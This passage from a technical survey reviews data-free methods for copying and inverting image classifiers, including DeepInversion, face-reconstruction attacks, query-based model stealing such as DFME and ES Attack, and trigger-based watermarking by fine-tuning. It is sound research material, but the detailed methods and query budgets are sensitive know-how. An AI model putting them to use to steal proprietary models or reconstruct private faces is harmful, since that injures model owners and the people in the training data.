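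If the parameters for cat are 1.0 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the average list is 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. Individual lists vary widely, and about a third give dog a higher probability than cat. A builder should therefore count the examples in each class by the target model's final predictions, not by the class that supplied the parameters. Multiplying all three parameters by 0.1 keeps the average the same but puts most of the probability in each list on one class. Nayak and colleagues drew half of their lists with the scaled parameters and half with the unscaled ones.

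They then trained small substitute models on the data impressions alone.

| Task | Data impressions | Accuracy from impressions | Accuracy from original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24,000 | 98.77% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48,000 | 79.62% | 89.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 69.56% | 80.08% |

In their comparison, data impressions were consistently better substitutes than class impressions, and adding more class impressions helped less. But ordinary photographs may be better than either. On CIFAR-10, the balanced mixture of public images in Nayak and colleagues' 2020 work came within three points of the original images, while data impressions fell more than ten points short.

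### Matching the model's stored statistics

Many convolutional networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the features passing through them. During training, each of these layers keeps a running average and variance for every feature, and the model file still contains these numbers after the training images are gone. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, use them to make generated images resemble the original data inside the network. Their method, DeepInversion, adds this penalty to the classification loss and smoothness terms:

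R = Σ_l ‖μ_l − μ̂_l‖ + Σ_l ‖σ²_l − σ̂²_l‖

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the averages and variances that a batch of generated images produces at layer l, and μ̂_l and σ̂²_l are the stored values. If a layer has one feature with a stored average of 0.4 and a stored variance of 0.1, and the batch produces an average of 1.1 and a variance of 0.5, the layer adds 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 to the penalty.

An adaptive version also rewards images for which the target model and the partly trained substitute give different predictions, so that later batches cover what the substitute has not yet learned. The table shows the substitutes' accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Yin and colleagues added each term.

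| Terms used to make the images | VGG-11 copied into VGG-11 | ResNet-34 copied into ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Plus smoothness and a limit on pixel size | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| Plus stored statistics | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Plus disagreement | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| Target model | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Images made only to raise a class score are almost useless for training, even though the target model classifies them confidently. Most of the improvement comes from using the stored statistics, probably because they constrain every layer, not just the output.

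Results on ImageNet were weaker. Yin and colleagues copied a ResNet-50 with 77.26% accuracy into an untrained network of the same design. After 90 passes, the new network reached 68.0% accuracy with 140,000 DeepInversion images and 72.3% with 127,000 real photographs from COCO. With the generated images, it reached 73.8% only after 250 passes with mixup.

Making 215,000 images took 2,800 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or about 47 seconds per image. Starting at half resolution and enlarging the image partway through reduced this time more than tenfold. The builder needs to generate the images only once, since they can be used for several substitutes. *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used only 1,024 images, with about 200 steps per batch, to restore accuracy after removing weights from a network. The images had dream-like textures but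 were good enough for that purpose.

Yin and colleagues also found that their images shared similar colours and backgrounds. They suggest that the network stores little information about backgrounds, so grass becomes plain green and the sea plain blue, and that starting every image from the same kind of noise makes them more alike. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* describes a method that made generated images more varied by exchanging features between them, but this blurred the boundaries between classes and lowered accuracy.

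Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches, usually have no batch normalisation layers and so no stored statistics to match. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) inverts these models and saves patches of the image at four stages of the process. The earliest patches contain general features, and the latest are the most specific to a class. The earliest patches worked best for restoring the accuracy of models converted to 8-bit weights and the latest worked worst, so the images that show a class most clearly are not always the most useful for training.

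### Finding what public images share

A less demanding approach is to group the images the builder already has by the target model's predictions and look for what the images in each group have in common. The simplest summary of a group is its pixel-by-pixel average, but averaging blurs together objects in different positions, so only carefully aligned pictures such as portraits give a recognisable result.

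Averaging the features from the target model's second-to-last layer avoids much of this problem, because those features depend less on position. This average is called a *feature centroid*. The builder should compare it with the average over the whole pool, because the pool itself may be unusual in ways unrelated to the class. For example, if the centroid for one class is (2.1, 5.0) and the pool's average is (2.0, 3.0), only the second feature distinguishes the class. The builder can then look for images with high values of that feature, or adjust an image until its features match the centroid.

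A simple average can reveal as much about training images as an elaborate reconstruction. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) trained a decoder to recover individual training images from information that an auditing method would share. The decoder's output scored 12.4 decibels for similarity to the originals, where higher is closer, and an average of each class's original images scored 12.6. Both figures correspond to a typical pixel error of nearly a quarter of the brightness range. A builder without the originals can only average public images, which would probably be further off.

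In *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) combine grouping with a search. For each class, they rank all public images by the target model's score for that class and keep the top 30. Every class therefore gets 30 images, even if the model never ranks that class first for any image, and the same image can appear in several classes. The selected faces often share the target person's hair colour, skin tone or sex, but clearly belong to other people.

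These images train a *conditional generator*, a network that turns random numbers and a class name into a picture. The next stage searches for random numbers whose picture scores highly for the chosen person. The generator restricts the search to plausible faces. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) explains that current inversion methods work this way because changing pixels directly gives unrealistic images.

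Yuan, Chen and colleagues also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss. Its gradient for the target class's logit is p_c − 1, where p_c is the target class's probability, so the search nearly stops when p_c reaches 0.99 and the gradient shrinks to −0.01. Their *max-margin loss* subtracts the target class's logit from the highest logit among the other classes. Its gradient for the target logit is always −1, so the search doesn't slow down as p_c rises.

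The method requires the model's weights. It was tested on a VGG-16 face recogniser trained on 1,000 people from the CelebA collection. The table shows how often a separate evaluation network recognised the reconstructed face as the intended person.

| Public photographs | Best earlier method | Yuan, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Other people in CelebA | 63% | 97% |
| FFHQ, a varied set of portraits | 34% | 89% |
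| FaceScrub, faces collected from the web | 5% | 55% |

The choice of public photographs made a large difference even though all three collections contain faces. The number of images kept per class mattered little.

### Patterns that satisfy the model but not the eye

The evaluation network in that table was a poor stand-in for a human observer. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that did not resemble the intended person and ran them through networks like those used for scoring. The evaluation network still classified 97.55% of the failures from Yuan, Chen and colleagues' method as the intended person. For comparison, Ho and colleagues assigned random names to photographs of unrelated people, and the network classified none of them as the person named.

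For another inversion method, two evaluation networks accepted 89.04% and 73.95% of the failed images, against less than 1% of unrelated photographs. These rates leave out the successful reconstructions, so they don't mean that the methods almost always fail. But when Ho and colleagues used general-purpose AI models as judges, they found high rates of false success in all 27 setups they examined. They argue that this happens because the evaluation network has learned the same task from the same private photographs as the target model, so an image that exploits one network's weaknesses tends to exploit the other's.

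This also weakens an argument that Yin and colleagues make for DeepInversion. Other ImageNet networks correctly classified 80% to 94% of the images that DeepInversion generated from a ResNet-50, compared with 7% to 28% of images made without the stored statistics, so the statistics made the images far less specific to one network. But all these networks had learned the same task from the same photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence that a person would recognize the class in the images.

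High confidence is no better as a test. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the target model gave unrecognisable reconstructions about the same confidence as real images of the class. In *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026), Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues computed random-looking images with nearly perfect class scores. They worked backwards from the output one layer at a time, adding random changes that don't affect the layer's output. In the three-pixel classifier above, for example, raising the first pixel by 0.1 and the second by 0.2 changes neither the cat score nor the dog score.

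An unrecognisable image can still help train a substitute, but an auditor who wants to know what the original photographs looked like can't rely on a pattern without checking it against real images of the class.

### Working from outputs alone

All the searches above need the target model's gradients, which an online service does not provide. If the service returns probabilities, a builder can estimate a gradient by changing one colour value at a time, but that takes 150,528 queries for each step on a 224 × 224 colour image. If the service returns only the top label, a small change usually leaves that label the same, so the builder cannot tell how to adjust the image.

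Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, take the gradients from a local substitute model. The more successful of their two versions repeats these steps:

1. Send a batch of images, at first pure noise, to the target model and store its answers.
2. Train the substitute on them for ten passes.
3. Draw random lists of probabilities from Dirichlet distributions, without using the target model's weights.
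4. For each list, start from noise and adjust the pixels for 30 steps until the *substitute's* output is close to it.
5. Use these images as the next batch.

In early rounds, the images mostly reflect the substitute's errors, so the target model has to label every new batch. As the substitute improves, the images reveal more about the target, although people still can't recognise anything in them.

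With the target model's full probabilities, the substitute reached 93.97% accuracy on house numbers, compared with the target's 95.40%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 84.60%, compared with the target's 91.12%, while training on noise alone gave 11.72%. On MNIST, however, a suitable public collection worked better than the computed images. Training on images of handwritten Japanese characters gave 98.96%, compared with 92.03% for the computed images.

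The evidence for label-only access is thinner. When Yuan, Ding and colleagues rounded every probability to 0 or 1, the copies' accuracy stayed above 80% on MNIST and on the Japanese characters. In another test, the model returned only the top class and its probability, and accuracy for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.79% to 69.64%. Vo and colleagues, who work from top labels, have since reported better results on harder images. Their method beat the strongest earlier one by 21 points on ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and they attribute such gains largely to more varied synthetic images.

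ES Attack's main obstacle is the number of queries it needs. It used about 120 million queries for each of the simpler tasks, at an estimated cost of $30,000 per task, and 750 million for CIFAR-10, at an estimated $187,500. On a ResNet-34 classifier for CIFAR-10, ES Attack used 25,000 times as many queries as Jindal and colleagues did with randomly chosen photographs, but its copy was only about five percentage points more accurate than theirs. Computing patterns this way therefore makes sense only when no suitable photographs are available or queries cost almost nothing.

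## Generating new images

Computing class patterns one image at a time is slow because the work done on one image doesn't help with the next. A trained *generator* avoids this repetition because it needs only new random numbers to make each new image. A builder can train a generator from scratch, guided by the target model's predictions, or download one already trained on photographs from the web.

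### Training a generator against the substitute

Training from scratch works as a contest between two networks:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of images.
2. The target model labels them.
3. The training program adjusts the substitute to bring its answers closer to the target's.
4. The program generates another batch and adjusts the generator the opposite way, towards images on which the substitute and the target disagree more.
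5. These steps repeat until the query budget runs out.

If r stands for the random numbers, x = G(r) for the generated image, and t(x) and s(x) for the outputs of the target and the substitute, the objective is

min_s max_G E_r [ L(t(x), s(x)) ]

Here L measures the disagreement between the target and the substitute, and E_r is the average over random inputs. Suppose the target returns (0.90, 0.10) for a grey blur and the substitute returns (0.85, 0.15). For a striped pattern, the target returns (0.20, 0.80) and the substitute returns (0.70, 0.30). The KL divergence is 0.01 for the blur and 0.53 for the stripes, so training pushes the generator towards stripes. Once the substitute has learned how the target labels stripes, the two models no longer disagree much on them, and training pushes the generator towards other images.

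In an early version of this contest, the generator often left out whole classes. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore gave the generator in *DaST* a separate branch for each class, and added a loss that grows when an image requested for one class gets a different label. Computing that loss exactly would require the target's gradients, so they used the substitute's label instead of the target's. To measure success, they altered test images to fool the substitute and counted how many also fooled the target. On MNIST, one method of altering images fooled the target 96.4% of the time when the substitute had learned from the target's probabilities, and 64.6% when it had learned only from the top labels. The rate was 85.7% when the substitute was a network trained on the original images. The design works best for tasks with few classes, because each class adds a branch to the generator.

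### Estimating the missing gradient

To adjust the generator, the program needs to know how the disagreement would change if each pixel changed. It can compute the substitute's part of this exactly but has no access to the target's weights. Two methods from 2020 estimate the gradient from extra queries. They shift the image slightly in m random directions u₁ to u_m, query the target again, and compute

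g ≈ (d/m) Σ_i u_i · [L(x + εu_i) − L(x)] / ε

where d is the number of values in the image and ε is the size of the shift. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, explain why the program shifts the image and not the generator's weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the generator has millions of weights, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of values. The program can then carry the estimate back from the image to the generator's weights without any further queries.

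The estimate takes m additional queries per image, where m is the number of directions (*MEGEX*, 2021). With ten directions and a batch of 256 images, one generator update takes 2,816 queries, compared with 256 for a substitute update. Truong, Walls and colleagues found in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) that even rough estimates were enough to train the generator. Their method is usually called DFME.

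Truong and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence, whose gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as the substitute improves. They instead sum the absolute differences between the two models' logits, each of which has a gradient of +1 or −1 however small the difference. If the target returns only probabilities, the program takes their logarithms and subtracts the average logarithm from each. For the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, this gives 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, which are the original logits of 3, 1 and 0 minus their average.

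DFME used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy, and the substitute reached about 88%. Truong and colleagues also copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using ordinary image pools. Substitutes reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs, but at most 66.6% with house numbers and at most 37.2% with handwritten digits. A generator trained from scratch can therefore produce a more accurate substitute than an unsuitable image pool does, but not a more accurate one than a good pool does.

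Kariyappa and colleagues report copies with 91% to 99% of the target's accuracy on four tasks. When they had 100 of the original training images to guide the generator, the copies reached 97% to 100% and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries. Even a few original images are therefore worth using if a builder can obtain them.

### When the target returns only top labels

Gradient estimation fails if the target returns only its top label, because most small shifts leave that label unchanged. If a shift crosses a decision boundary, the output jumps from 0 to 1. Dividing that jump by an ε of 0.001 gives a slope of 1,000, which reveals little about where the boundary is. Later methods take all their gradients from the substitute and differ in what they train the generator to produce.

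Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, train it to produce images that resemble some available collection and cover every class. The collection can be photographs unrelated to the target's task, or 50,000 computer drawings of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. A *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the collection from the generator's output, supplies a loss for images that look out of place. For class balance, they add the loss

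L_div = Σ_k α_k log α_k

where α_k is the substitute's average probability for class k over a batch. This is minus the entropy, so it is lowest when the average is even. In a two-class task, a batch with outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has an average of (0.5, 0.5) and a loss of −0.69. If both outputs are (0.9, 0.1), the loss is −0.33. But two ambiguous images with outputs of (0.5, 0.5) also score −0.69, so a good value doesn't prove that each class has clear examples.

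Sanyal and colleagues used eight million top-label queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.6% accurate. The copy reached 84.5% accuracy with drawn shapes and 92.1% with photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. When they copied a 100-class model that was 78.5% accurate, the copy reached only 43.6% with the shapes, compared with 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs. The reported eight million queries exclude another 100,000 that they used to prepare the generator and the substitute.

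### Searching near the boundary

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, also wanted the copy to keep the target's resistance to small image changes meant to fool it. Some owners build this resistance by training a classifier on deliberately altered images. This training is expensive, so a copy that inherits the resistance is worth more to a thief. The resistance is measured by *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them, in this case by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per colour value.

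In each round, the method trains a temporary generator to produce images that the substitute assigns to requested classes, and stores these images in a memory bank. It then draws older and newer images from the bank and adjusts their pixels for ten steps to raise the entropy of the substitute's output, which moves the images towards decision boundaries. Finally, the target labels the adjusted images, and the substitute is trained on those labels.

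Raising the entropy of the predicted probabilities allows an image to end up between any two or three similar classes, so the images cover more of the decision boundary. An earlier approach aimed for equal probabilities across all classes, which gathers the images at the few points where all classes meet.

| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Copy by Yuan and colleagues | 77.86% | 39.51% |
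| Copy trained on generated images altered in the usual way | 36.15% | 11.43% |

The copy kept most of the target's accuracy and robustness without using any natural images. However, it took 38.4 million queries, which would cost $38,400 at a dollar per thousand. The memory bank doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the program adjusts a stored image each time it reuses it, and the target has to label the new version. Halving the query budget lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points and robust accuracy by 3 to 5.

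Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, tried to make each query more useful. They argue that a generator trained to produce confident images wastes queries, because the target and the substitute usually agree on them. Their generator's loss also penalizes uneven output probabilities and images in the same class that are too similar. If the two models agree on an image, the program flips or rotates it and reuses its label without another query. Images on which the models disagree get five times the weight in training.

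Encouraging variety helped most on CIFAR-10, where the loss for similar images gave 40.8% accuracy alone, the loss for uneven probabilities gave 23.1%, and the full method gave 43.8%. Pei and colleagues used 30,000 top-label queries and beat an earlier method that reached 39.5% with 50,000. But Pal and colleagues got 76.8% fidelity from 30,000 randomly chosen photographs. Although the networks and measures differ, there seems to be little reason to generate images from scratch on this budget if suitable photographs are available. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their images, like those of earlier methods, have no recognisable content.

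### Knowing when to stop

The generator's output keeps changing during training, so the substitute may forget what it learned from earlier images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows how large this effect can be in DisGUIDE, an earlier method that trains several substitutes. DisGUIDE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Someone copying the target without images from its task can't tell which version of the substitute is more accurate.

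DisGUIDE trains the generator to produce images on which the substitutes disagree. If two substitutes give different labels, at least one must differ from the target, so a query will correct it. Nguyen and colleagues keep both this idea and DisGUIDE's practice of replaying up to a million stored images with their labels, which takes no new queries. Since both methods use replay, it doesn't explain why theirs is more stable.

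Their change is to the generator's training. In each round, the program copies the generator, trains the copy for two steps against the current substitutes, and uses it to make the images. It then moves the original generator's weights θ only part of the way towards the copy's weights θ′:

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.70 in the copy, an ε of 0.1 changes it to 0.52. This lets the generator adapt to the current substitutes while still making images similar to those that worked in earlier rounds. After ten million top-label queries, the new method reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.8% for DisGUIDE. Over the second quarter of the query budget, it averaged 76.4% to DisGUIDE's 61.2%, so the advantage is much larger for a copier who has to stop early.

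An auditor who has the original test images could use them to pick the point in training when the substitute is most accurate. Reporting that accuracy would overstate what a customer without those images could achieve. It is fairer to report the accuracy at the end of a budget fixed in advance.

### Starting from a text-to-image model

A generator trained from scratch uses many of its early queries on noise, whereas a downloaded *diffusion model* can produce recognisable pictures immediately. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, which applies these steps to a compressed version of the picture, called a *latent code*, and uses a text prompt to steer the result.

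In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 images for each task from prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They shrank the images to the target's input size and trained the substitute on them, using the class names as labels. They sent a small, balanced selection to the target only after this initial training, then continued training with the top labels it returned.

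A substitute for a CIFAR-10 target with 93.9% accuracy scored 80.6% before making any queries, about 81.5% after 5,000 queries and 87.9% after 200,000. Most of its ability came from the image generator and the class names, not from the target. The substitute may compete with the target commercially, but its accuracy is a poor measure of how much the target has leaked. To estimate the leak, an auditor should subtract the score at zero queries. When the target returned probabilities, 5,000 queries raised accuracy to 88.8%, so those answers contributed substantially.

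A class name may not produce the kind of picture that the target expects. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, found that simple prompts also produced drawings, landscapes and pictures of text. For some CIFAR-100 classes, the target assigned fewer than 10% of the images to the class in the prompt. Their remedy has four steps:

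1. Generate images from class names, and query the target with each image and a slightly noisy copy.
2. Keep images whose answer hardly changes, up to about ten per class, and store their latent codes.
3. Shift, rotate, crop or blend these codes, and have Stable Diffusion turn the results into new pictures.
4. Label the new pictures with the target and train the substitute.

Augmenting the codes avoids the blank corners that a rotated photograph would have, because the diffusion model fills them in. The filter finds pictures that the target classifies stably. Shao and colleagues describe these as likely members of the target's training set, although generated pictures can't literally be members.

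With a CIFAR-100 target that returned probabilities, 97.6% of test images altered using the substitute fooled the target, compared with 60.9% when the substitute was trained on images from plain prompts. Filtering without augmenting the codes gave only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the new variations. The substitute's accuracy is not reported, and a high attack success rate doesn't establish that the substitute is accurate.

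Writing prompts also requires knowing what the classes are, and a service might return only a label such as "class 7". *Stealix* (2025) avoids the need for class names by refining its prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the ones that work best.

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches the latent codes directly. Each code has 16,384 numbers, so the method searches a much smaller space and uses a fixed random matrix to turn each point into a full code. A statistical model predicts the untried point where the target's answer will have the highest entropy. The program generates a group of similar pictures around that point, queries the target with all of them and updates the model's predictions. The table gives the percentage agreement with a house-number classifier that returned only top labels.

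| Source of images | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMEx | 52.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| Public images, as in Knockoff Nets | 45.2 | 68.4 | 91.2 |
| Generator trained from scratch (DFME) | 35.6 | 75.2 | 94.1 |

DiMEx leads the trained generator by the most at the start but has fallen behind it once 100,000 queries have been made. These results are also hard to reconcile with the method, whose search maximises the entropy of the target's answer. A top label alone always has zero entropy, so the search as described would have nothing to guide it. DFME also needs probabilities to estimate its gradients.

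### Comparing the methods

The table lists results for CIFAR-10, the task that most of these methods share. The last column gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent, except for DiMEx, where it gives agreement with the target.

| Method | Queries | Target returns | Source of image knowledge | Target model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 20 million | Probabilities | None | ResNet-34, 95.5% | 88.1 |
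| Sanyal and colleagues | 8 million | Top label | Drawn shapes | ResNet-34, 95.6% | 84.5 |
| Sanyal and colleagues | 8 million | Top label | Unrelated photographs | ResNet-34, 95.6% | 92.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 38.4 million | Top label | None | Robust ResNet-18, 82.6% | 77.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 10 million | Top label | None | ResNet-34, 95.6% | 85.2 |
| Pei and colleagues | 30,000 | Top label | None | ResNet-34 | 43.9 |
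| Shi and colleagues | 0 | Nothing | Stable Diffusion and class names | ResNet-34, 93.9% | 80.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | 5,000 | Top label | Stable Diffusion and class names | ResNet-34, 93.9% | 81.5 |
| Thesia and Suthar | 2,000 | Top label | Stable Diffusion | ResNet-34 started from ImageNet weights | 41.5 |

The rows don't form a ranking. Robust training made Yuan and colleagues' target less accurate, and their copy kept 94% of the target's accuracy. Shi and colleagues' substitute had trained on 200,000 generated pictures before its first query, which probably explains most of its lead over DiMEx.

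Results for a single method also vary widely between papers. The next table shows what five groups reported for DFME on CIFAR-10.

| Reported by | Queries | DFME's result |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 30 million | 59.1% accuracy |
| Pei and colleagues | 250,000 | 12.4% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar, with probabilities | 100,000 | 87.8% agreement |
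| Shi and colleagues, with probabilities | 5,000 | 10.8% accuracy |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that image scaling is one cause. Generators usually produce pixel values between −1 and 1, and they found that DisGUIDE's developers had scaled the target's own images to the same range. A real copier might not know the target's range, so Nguyen and colleagues left the images unscaled. The difference in scaling could also explain part of DFME's low score in their tests, but not how DFME nearly matched its original result in Thesia and Suthar's tests with one two-hundredth of the queries. Until someone reproduces that baseline, DiMEx's margin over trained generators is weak evidence.

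### Whether a pretrained generator is "data-free"

Authors disagree about whether a method is "data-free" even when it uses only simple drawings. Sanyal and colleagues call their method data-free when it uses drawn shapes, while *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) argues that using a collection of shapes means a method is not data-free. Shao and colleagues apply the term to Stable Diffusion because it was not trained on the target's images, but it was trained on part of LAION, an enormous collection of captioned web pictures.

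Shao and colleagues' usage is reasonable for an owner who has lost the original images, because the method doesn't need them, but it is misleading for comparing methods. A pretrained generator contains a great deal of information from public photographs, so the fair comparison is with a well-chosen pool of photographs, not with a generator that starts from noise. Some of those public photographs may also overlap with the target's data, since CIFAR-10's pictures came from the web too.

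The distinction matters most for unusual images. Thesia and Suthar say that medical and industrial imaging lack a suitable public pool, but they tested DiMEx on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. Stable Diffusion may have seen few retina scans with reliable disease grades, so a prompt naming one grade could produce a convincing picture of another. None of the experiments above shows that pretrained generators solve this problem.

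### Signs that generation is failing

A generator can end up producing the same few pictures with small changes, which researchers call *mode collapse*. The class histogram may not show this, as it may not show repeated photographs. A builder can detect mode collapse by generating a few hundred images from different random numbers and computing the near-duplicate score for pairs of them.

Missing classes are easier to find. In Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the initial generator produced very few images for three of the ten classes. Adding the class-balance loss made the distribution nearly even and raised accuracy by about six points. As with data impressions, an image's class is the label the target gives it. If the builder requests 1,000 pictures of otters and the target labels 80 of them "otter", the dataset has 80 examples of that class and 920 of other classes.

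Generated pictures can also be too clean. Prompts tend to produce a single, clear object, and a filter that keeps only pictures with stable answers removes those near a boundary between classes. The target then gives confident labels that the substitute already predicts, so the substitute learns little from further queries. Low training loss can hide this problem. When Shi and colleagues ran DisGUIDE with 5,000 queries, the substitute's loss stayed near zero, yet its accuracy was only 12.6%, barely better than guessing. If the two models agree on almost every new picture, the builder can test both on a few hundred varied public photographs. Frequent disagreement on those means the generated pictures no longer expose the substitute's errors.

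## Inserting a watermark with substitute data

To watermark a finished classifier without its training images, the owner fine-tunes the target model itself on a substitute dataset. Apart from answering the trigger with the chosen class, the model should behave as before. The steps are:

1. Run the substitute dataset through the target model and store the probabilities.
2. Set some images aside for testing.
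3. Take about a tenth of the rest, add the trigger to them and change their labels to the chosen class.
4. Fine-tune the model on the marked and unmarked images together.
5. On the test images, check that the new model agrees with the old one when there is no trigger, and count how often it outputs the chosen class when there is one.
6. Before releasing the model, make a timestamped record of the trigger, the marked images and the chosen class.

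The count in the fifth step is the *watermark success rate*. The owner should leave out any image that the old model already assigned to the chosen class, because it would count as a success even without a watermark.

### The two loss terms

The fine-tuning minimises

L = Σ_{x∈U} ℓ(f(x), f₀(x)) + Σ_{x∈M} ℓ(f(Γ(x)), t)

Here f₀ is the model before fine-tuning, f is the model being fine-tuned, U and M are the unmarked and marked images, Γ adds the trigger, t is the chosen class and ℓ is cross-entropy. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to those of f₀, and the second trains the model to predict t when the trigger is present.

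Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and the owner chooses truck as the label for marked images. The old model gives an unmarked image probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. When fine-tuning starts, the new model gives the same probabilities, so the first term is 0.802. This is its lowest possible value for that soft label, so its gradient is zero. A marked image with a truck probability of 0.05 contributes a loss of 3.00, so the first update comes entirely from the second term. If that update shifts the unmarked image's probabilities to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the first term rises to 0.825 and its gradient starts pushing them back toward the old model's values.

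The loss needs its second term to change the model, but with that term alone, the model could reach zero loss by labelling every picture "truck". Giving the marked images a variety of labels rules out that shortcut but doesn't protect the model's accuracy on ordinary images. In *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, Li and Wang (2022) fine-tuned models on nothing but 50 trigger images with pseudorandom labels, and this accuracy always collapsed.

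*Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had already used a trained network's own predictions as targets to watermark it when no labels are available, a method it calls "distill-to-embed". The first term protects the model's behaviour only on the kinds of input that the unmarked images cover, so a narrow pool can leave much of the model unprotected, just as it produces a poor copy.

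### A watermark from one photograph

Yu and colleagues made their substitute dataset by cutting 45,000 crops from a single picture, using Asano and Saeed's procedure. They labelled the crops with the target model and added a trigger to 10% of them. The owner keeps the source picture secret, so nobody else can recreate the marked images. Fine-tuning took 20 passes for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs and 30 for CIFAR-100.

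They tried six triggers on each task, including an overlay in the style of an ordinary image watermark, an 8 × 8 square, a nearly invisible pattern and a smooth pattern without sharp edges. Of the triggers that lowered accuracy by less than three points, they recommended the two with the highest success rates. The table gives results in per cent for a street scene called "City".

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success on substitute images | Success on original-type images |
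|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Overlay | 94.00 | 91.02 | 95.66 | 97.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 94.00 | 91.78 | 94.23 | 93.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Square | 72.34 | 69.78 | 87.61 | 70.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Invisible | 72.34 | 69.48 | 58.34 | 70.46 |
| Traffic signs | Smooth | 93.66 | 91.46 | 94.42 | 13.29 |
| Traffic signs | Overlay | 93.66 | 90.89 | 75.13 | 74.35 |

An owner without the original images can't check the three-point limit. They have to rely on how often the watermarked model agrees with the old one on substitute images, which may miss damage that appears only on real images. The success rates on substitute images were also measured on the same crops used in fine-tuning. This is reasonable for verification because the owner will present those crops later, but it doesn't show how well the watermark works on new crops.

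The smooth trigger worked on 94.42% of marked crops but only 13.29% of marked traffic signs. The model had apparently learned to respond to the trigger combined with the look of the crops. An owner who tested this watermark on real signs might conclude that it had failed, so the owner has to verify it with the substitute images. One advantage is that an ordinary user is less likely to set off such a watermark by accident.

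A suspect could try to avoid verification by refusing unusual images. Yu and colleagues tested a standard method of detecting out-of-distribution inputs, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The method scored about 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.36 and 0.49 on the other two tasks. Most of the crops would therefore be hard to filter out on those two tasks, but the CIFAR-10 score is high enough to be a concern.

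The source picture mattered as much as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the crowded picture "Animals" gave success rates of 98.80% with the overlay and 96.22% with the square, slightly better than "City". The sparse photograph "Bridge" gave about 71.5% with either trigger. Asano and Saeed had also found that detailed pictures worked better for training copies. Combining "City" and "Animals" gave 96.38% with the overlay, so a second picture did not strengthen the watermark, although it would make the source harder to guess.

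### Making the watermark harder to remove

Fine-tuning may move the weights only slightly, and later changes to the model can then erase the watermark. Yu and colleagues therefore train the watermark to work across a small region around the final weights. For the first part of fine-tuning, they solve

min_w max_v L(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

At each update, the program looks for a small change v to the weights w that raises the loss as much as possible. It then updates w using the gradient computed at w + v. The parameter γ limits the size of v relative to the weights in each layer. With γ = 0.1, a layer whose weight vector has norm 20 can shift by a vector of norm at most 2. This *weight perturbation* simulates someone altering the model, and the update makes the watermark less sensitive to such alterations.

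During this phase they also penalise the KL divergence between the model's outputs for marked and unmarked images. The penalty is meant to protect ordinary accuracy, but it seems to conflict with the trigger term, which requires those outputs to differ. They did not test the penalty separately.

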